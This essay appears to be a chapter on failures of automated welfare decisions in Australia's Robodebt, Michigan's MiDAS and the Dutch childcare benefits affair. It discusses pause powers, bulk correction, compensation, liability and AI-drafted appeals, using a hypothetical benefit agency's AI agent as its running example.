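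Lawyers for unemployed people noticed the pattern, and a lawsuit in 2015 and state audits in 2016 drew attention to it. The agency then reviewed its fraud findings. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had involved staff, about 44,000 in total. Many findings were therefore wrong even when staff were involved. Their involvement may have helped, although those cases could also have been different to begin with.

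The agency refunded about 21 million US dollars. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay another 20 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims later. If a parent had missed part of her own contribution or couldn't find a document, officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. They also treated families as suspects for having used a particular childcare agency. From 2013, a risk model selected some applications for closer checks, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

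These recoveries went on from about 2005 to 2019. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, fought the authority for years. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament uncovered much of the rest of what it had done. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least 30,000 euros, and many are still waiting to be fully compensated for their losses.

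### The controls that were missing

| Case | Permission limit | Approval point | Appeal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Nothing blocked a debt that lacked evidence of fortnightly earnings | Often no official checked the evidence first | Rulings helped one person and left the rule in place |
| MiDAS | Silence was enough for a finding of fraud | No official had to decide whether the claimant meant to deceive | Notices went to unused accounts, so people missed the deadline |
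| Dutch benefits | Nothing tied the repayment to the size of the mistake | Officials took part but applied the harsh rule | The highest administrative court upheld that rule until October 2019 |

Requiring human approval would probably have prevented many of Michigan's errors, since an official who phoned a claimant could have learned that she had never seen the questions. The Dutch scheme and Robodebt each needed a different rule. Officials were already involved in the Netherlands, so requiring approval would have helped much less there, and in Robodebt an official told to accept averaged income as proof would have approved the debts.

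None of the three systems was an AI agent built on a language model. Robodebt and MiDAS mostly followed fixed rules, and the Dutch model only scored applications for people to check. A language model might have avoided some Robodebt errors by reading payslips. But the benefit office's agent can still treat a failure to reply as proof of guilt, put income in the wrong period and repeat a mistake across many cases overnight. Its mistakes may also be harder to trace. The Australian government could search for every debt that used averaging, whereas an agent might misread late wages in one file and read them correctly in the next.

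### Power to stop the system

The royal commission that investigated Robodebt concluded that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" at the beginning of 2017, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. The ministers who could have stopped it were also responsible for a package that the government expected to save 1.7 billion dollars, mostly through Robodebt. Someone without a stake in the savings should therefore also have the power to stop a system.

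The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. A body that can only audit still has to persuade the agency to act. In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, the policy paper that preceded the Australian bill on automation, Chaney (2026) calls for an independent body with enough money and power to enforce rules for automated systems.

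In the benefit office, a caseworker could pause a type of adverse action for ten working days, and an outside regulator could extend the pause. If a tribunal ruling rejects the agent's reasoning, a pause should start automatically and last until the office changes the rule or appeals. This would have made the 2017 rulings much harder to ignore.

The pause has to cover deductions already under way and debts with outside collectors, as well as new decisions. It should leave the agent able to restore payments, because switching off the whole agent would make people wait longer for their money.

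False alarms cost the office money. If it pauses 1,000 correct debt notices for two weeks, it gets its money two weeks late. Pausing correct suspensions costs more because the office may never recover what it pays to people who aren't eligible. An outside regulator should need stronger evidence for a long pause on suspensions than for a short one on debt notices.

### Reopening similar cases

Once a tribunal has ruled for the cleaner, the office can search its logs for everyone whose employer reported twice the usual wages in one month. The search should be broad, because missing a wrong decision could cost someone a month's income, while reviewing a correct one takes a few minutes. Caseworkers can then check a sample of cases outside the search results. If they find more late wages, the search was too narrow.

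The benefit office should include people who missed the deadline or paid without complaint in the correction. It also has to recalculate each case, because some of these people may have been overpaid for another reason. After a proper calculation, some Robodebt recipients owed a smaller debt, and others owed as much as they had paid or more. The office could promise that reopening a case will never increase the debt, so that nobody has a reason to avoid the correction.

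People shouldn't have to apply to have a bulk error repaired. In the second Robodebt settlement, group members had to register to receive compensation, which they hadn't needed to do in the first. About 125,000 people registered, fewer than a third of the number with unlawful debts. One objector warned the court that many vulnerable people wouldn't realise they had to register. People who didn't register still lost the right to bring the same claims separately, unless they had opted out. Any compensation money left at the end goes back to the government.

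Australia is again using applications, this time inviting a different group of more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation for unlawful benefit suspensions, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). An application makes sense for a loss that only the claimant knows about, such as a late fee. But the office already knows whose payments it stopped and how much it withheld, so it can return that money without an application.

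### Reversing what followed from the mistake

One wrong entry can set off several others. In November 2019, the government conceded a test case concerning a woman named Amato. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the court declared invalid her debt, the 10% penalty and the order that had seized her tax refund. If it had dealt only with the debt, she might have had to fight the penalty and the seizure separately.

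For the cleaner, the linked actions might include deductions, a fraud marker, a referral to a debt collector and a message to the housing office. The software should label each one with the original decision's identifier, so that a caseworker who cancels that decision sees everything that depended on it. Some actions have effects outside the office. If a collector has told a credit agency about the debt, for example, the benefit office has to ask for a correction and confirm that it was made.

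Compensation can reduce a person's benefits, because another program may count it as income. In September 2026, the Australian government proposed exempting the Robodebt payments from tax and income tests, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports. Parliament passed the law that month, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, recipients must still report changes in their bank balances and other assets. Any compensation they save could therefore still affect their benefits.

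### What a refund leaves out

Suppose the office suspends the cleaner's May payment of 450 euros and returns it in August. To pay her rent, she borrows 450 euros at 10% a month and owes 135 euros in interest after three months. Her landlord charges 40 euros for paying late. Returning the 450 euros corrects the payment record but leaves her 175 euros worse off.

If she couldn't borrow the money and her landlord evicted her, she would lose far more. A new flat at 90 euros more a month would cost her another 1,080 euros in the first year, plus moving costs, and the refund in August would cover none of this.

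The Robodebt settlement tries to cover such losses by offering people either a fixed payment or an individual assessment. People from whom the government wrongly took money can choose a fixed payment of 1,750 dollars without further proof. Those who paid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least what they had paid, can get 1,000 dollars if they show some other loss. An individual assessment pays up to 20,000 dollars for distress and similar harm that followed from a financial loss, and up to 50,000 dollars for a recognised psychiatric illness. A new category covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

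Fixed payments are quicker and spare people from finding old evidence, but they give the same amount to someone whose life was disrupted for a week and someone who lost a home. Individual assessment is fairer to the person who lost a home if she kept records of the loss. One objector pointed out that many victims had been too poor to see a doctor at the time, so they have no medical records.

The royal commission thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred higher welfare payments for everyone, according to SBS. Higher payments would reach people who never apply for compensation. But they wouldn't help former recipients who now have jobs, and someone who lost a flat would get no more than someone who never received a debt.

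### Class actions

A class action lets many people bring one case, which is valuable when each loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. But the case can end before the claimants know what happened. The first Robodebt settlement came before the royal commission published thousands of documents about what officials had known. Two group members used those documents to challenge the settlement, and a new settlement followed.

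Compensation through a class action is slow and expensive. Services Australia expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individual payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after Robodebt ended. Administration may cost up to 60 million dollars. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the company that financed the challenge planned to ask for 71.25 million dollars from the compensation fund. Beach allowed 35 million. Class actions are therefore a poor substitute for an office that reopens cases itself, but the threat of one may persuade the office to do so.

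### Who should pay

The new Robodebt claim alleged misfeasance in public office by five senior officials. Claimants have to show that an official acted unlawfully and caused damage, and that the official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness and the likely harm. The government settled without admitting liability, so no court decided whether the officials had committed misfeasance. Beach thought that the main difficulty would have been proving what the officials knew, and that it would have been easy to hold the government liable for their conduct.

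This standard fits an office that ignores warnings much better than one that makes an honest mistake. If the benefit office learns in June that its agent misreads late wages and lets it continue until December, the logs could be evidence of recklessness. For mistakes made before June, claimants might have to prove negligence, and courts often limit such claims against public bodies. A statute could instead require the office to repay direct losses, such as late fees and loan interest, whether or not anyone was at fault.

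Suppliers are harder to hold liable because claimants have no contract with them. In Michigan, claimants sued the companies behind MiDAS as well as state officials. The EU's revised product liability rules, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. But they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so claimants couldn't use them to recover a missed month of income support.

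Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues for enforceable accountability for both agencies and their vendors. The simplest arrangement for the cleaner, who is in no position to negotiate, is to claim everything from the office. The office can then recover its costs from the supplier under terms it negotiated before buying the agent. The office should still bear the loss if it caused the problem, for example by connecting a payment tool that the supplier had advised against.

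### Appeals that cost almost nothing to write

AI is also increasing the number of people who complain, because a chatbot can explain a refusal, find the deadline and draft an appeal in minutes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that the system that explains a decision should also tell claimants what evidence would strengthen their case. That system would need safeguards to stop an agency from using the explanations to discourage appeals.

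In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for signs that AI help with making requests is overloading public bodies. They searched across 12 countries and 13 areas of government. Language models found and developed the cases, and people checked them. They included a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other credible source who attributed the change to AI. From 2,288 candidate services, they identified 84 qualifying cases in 11 jurisdictions.

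Text-generating language models were the main mechanism in 87% of the cases. Submissions had become more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. Some German social courts largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters were more than 4,000 pages long.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the surges. Only 25 cases had figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Officials can recognise a chatbot's prose more easily than a form that an AI agent has filled in, so the sample probably over-represents long letters. The study may also have missed many real surges, because it included only those that someone had publicly blamed on AI. Government bodies themselves pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases, so AI probably contributed to at least some of the surges.

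Australia's workplace tribunal estimates that its workload has grown by 70% in three years, partly because of AI, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that people without lawyers filed 41,490 civil cases in US federal courts in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly double the average before generative AI.

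An increase in filings doesn't necessarily lead to more justice. *The New Pro Se* (2026) distinguishes being able to draft a filing from being able to get a useful result. It also notes that people may win more cases overall because more of them file, even if each case is no stronger. This could matter a lot for benefits, since so many people with good cases have never appealed.

### Why fees are the wrong answer

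Public bodies can quickly introduce fees, limits on submissions or compulsory appointments. They had used such barriers in 14 of the 84 cases, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect these measures to prevent most services from being overwhelmed, but warn that they deter poorer people and those less comfortable with technology.

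A fee is especially unfair for small benefit disputes. If the office wrongly cuts the cleaner's payment by 40 euros and an appeal costs 50, she loses money even if she wins. Refunding the fee to successful claimants prevents that loss, but she still needs 50 euros on the day she appeals. A company that files thousands of claims for a share of the proceeds can easily pay in advance.

Schmitz and colleagues suggest checking which services are most exposed, using digital identity to limit repeated submissions, and clarifying which responses are legal. Benefit appeals look exposed because a successful one is worth money and the difficulty of writing one used to deter people. The office could accept only one open appeal per decision and use a short form with space for documents. It should keep a paper and telephone route for people who can't use the digital one.

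### Appeal capacity

Suppose a tribunal can decide 1,000 benefit appeals a year. If half of the 5,000 people with wrongly suspended payments use a chatbot to appeal, the tribunal will need two and a half years to decide their 2,500 cases. If the office reopens all 5,000 cases after the first few rulings, most of those appeals become unnecessary. Correcting errors in groups is therefore also one of the best ways to save the tribunal time.

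This works only if someone notices that the appeals have the same cause. Three hundred nearly identical letters about late wages may come from 300 people who have the same problem and whose chatbots worded it alike. An office could be tempted to reject them together as spam. In the study, some authorities dismissed similar consultation responses in batches. The office could instead use AI to group the letters by the mistake they describe, then have a caseworker check several from each group against the payslips.

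An appeal also has to be able to change the result. Chaney's paper describes appeals in Australia's disability scheme where the tribunal can only order a new assessment, and the answers go back into the same tool. If the first assessment was right but the tool's rule is wrong, the person may win the appeal and receive the same amount again. A second appeal would add to the backlog without helping anyone.

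The royal commission recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection to continue. A pause like this lets the cleaner use the 50 euros a month to pay her rent during her appeal. One objection is that people will appeal just to delay payment, and chatbots make such appeals easier to write. But the office can still collect the cleaner's 400-euro debt after the appeal if she owes it. It can also put appeals with no stated reason in a quick queue, where a caseworker phones the claimant before rejecting the appeal.
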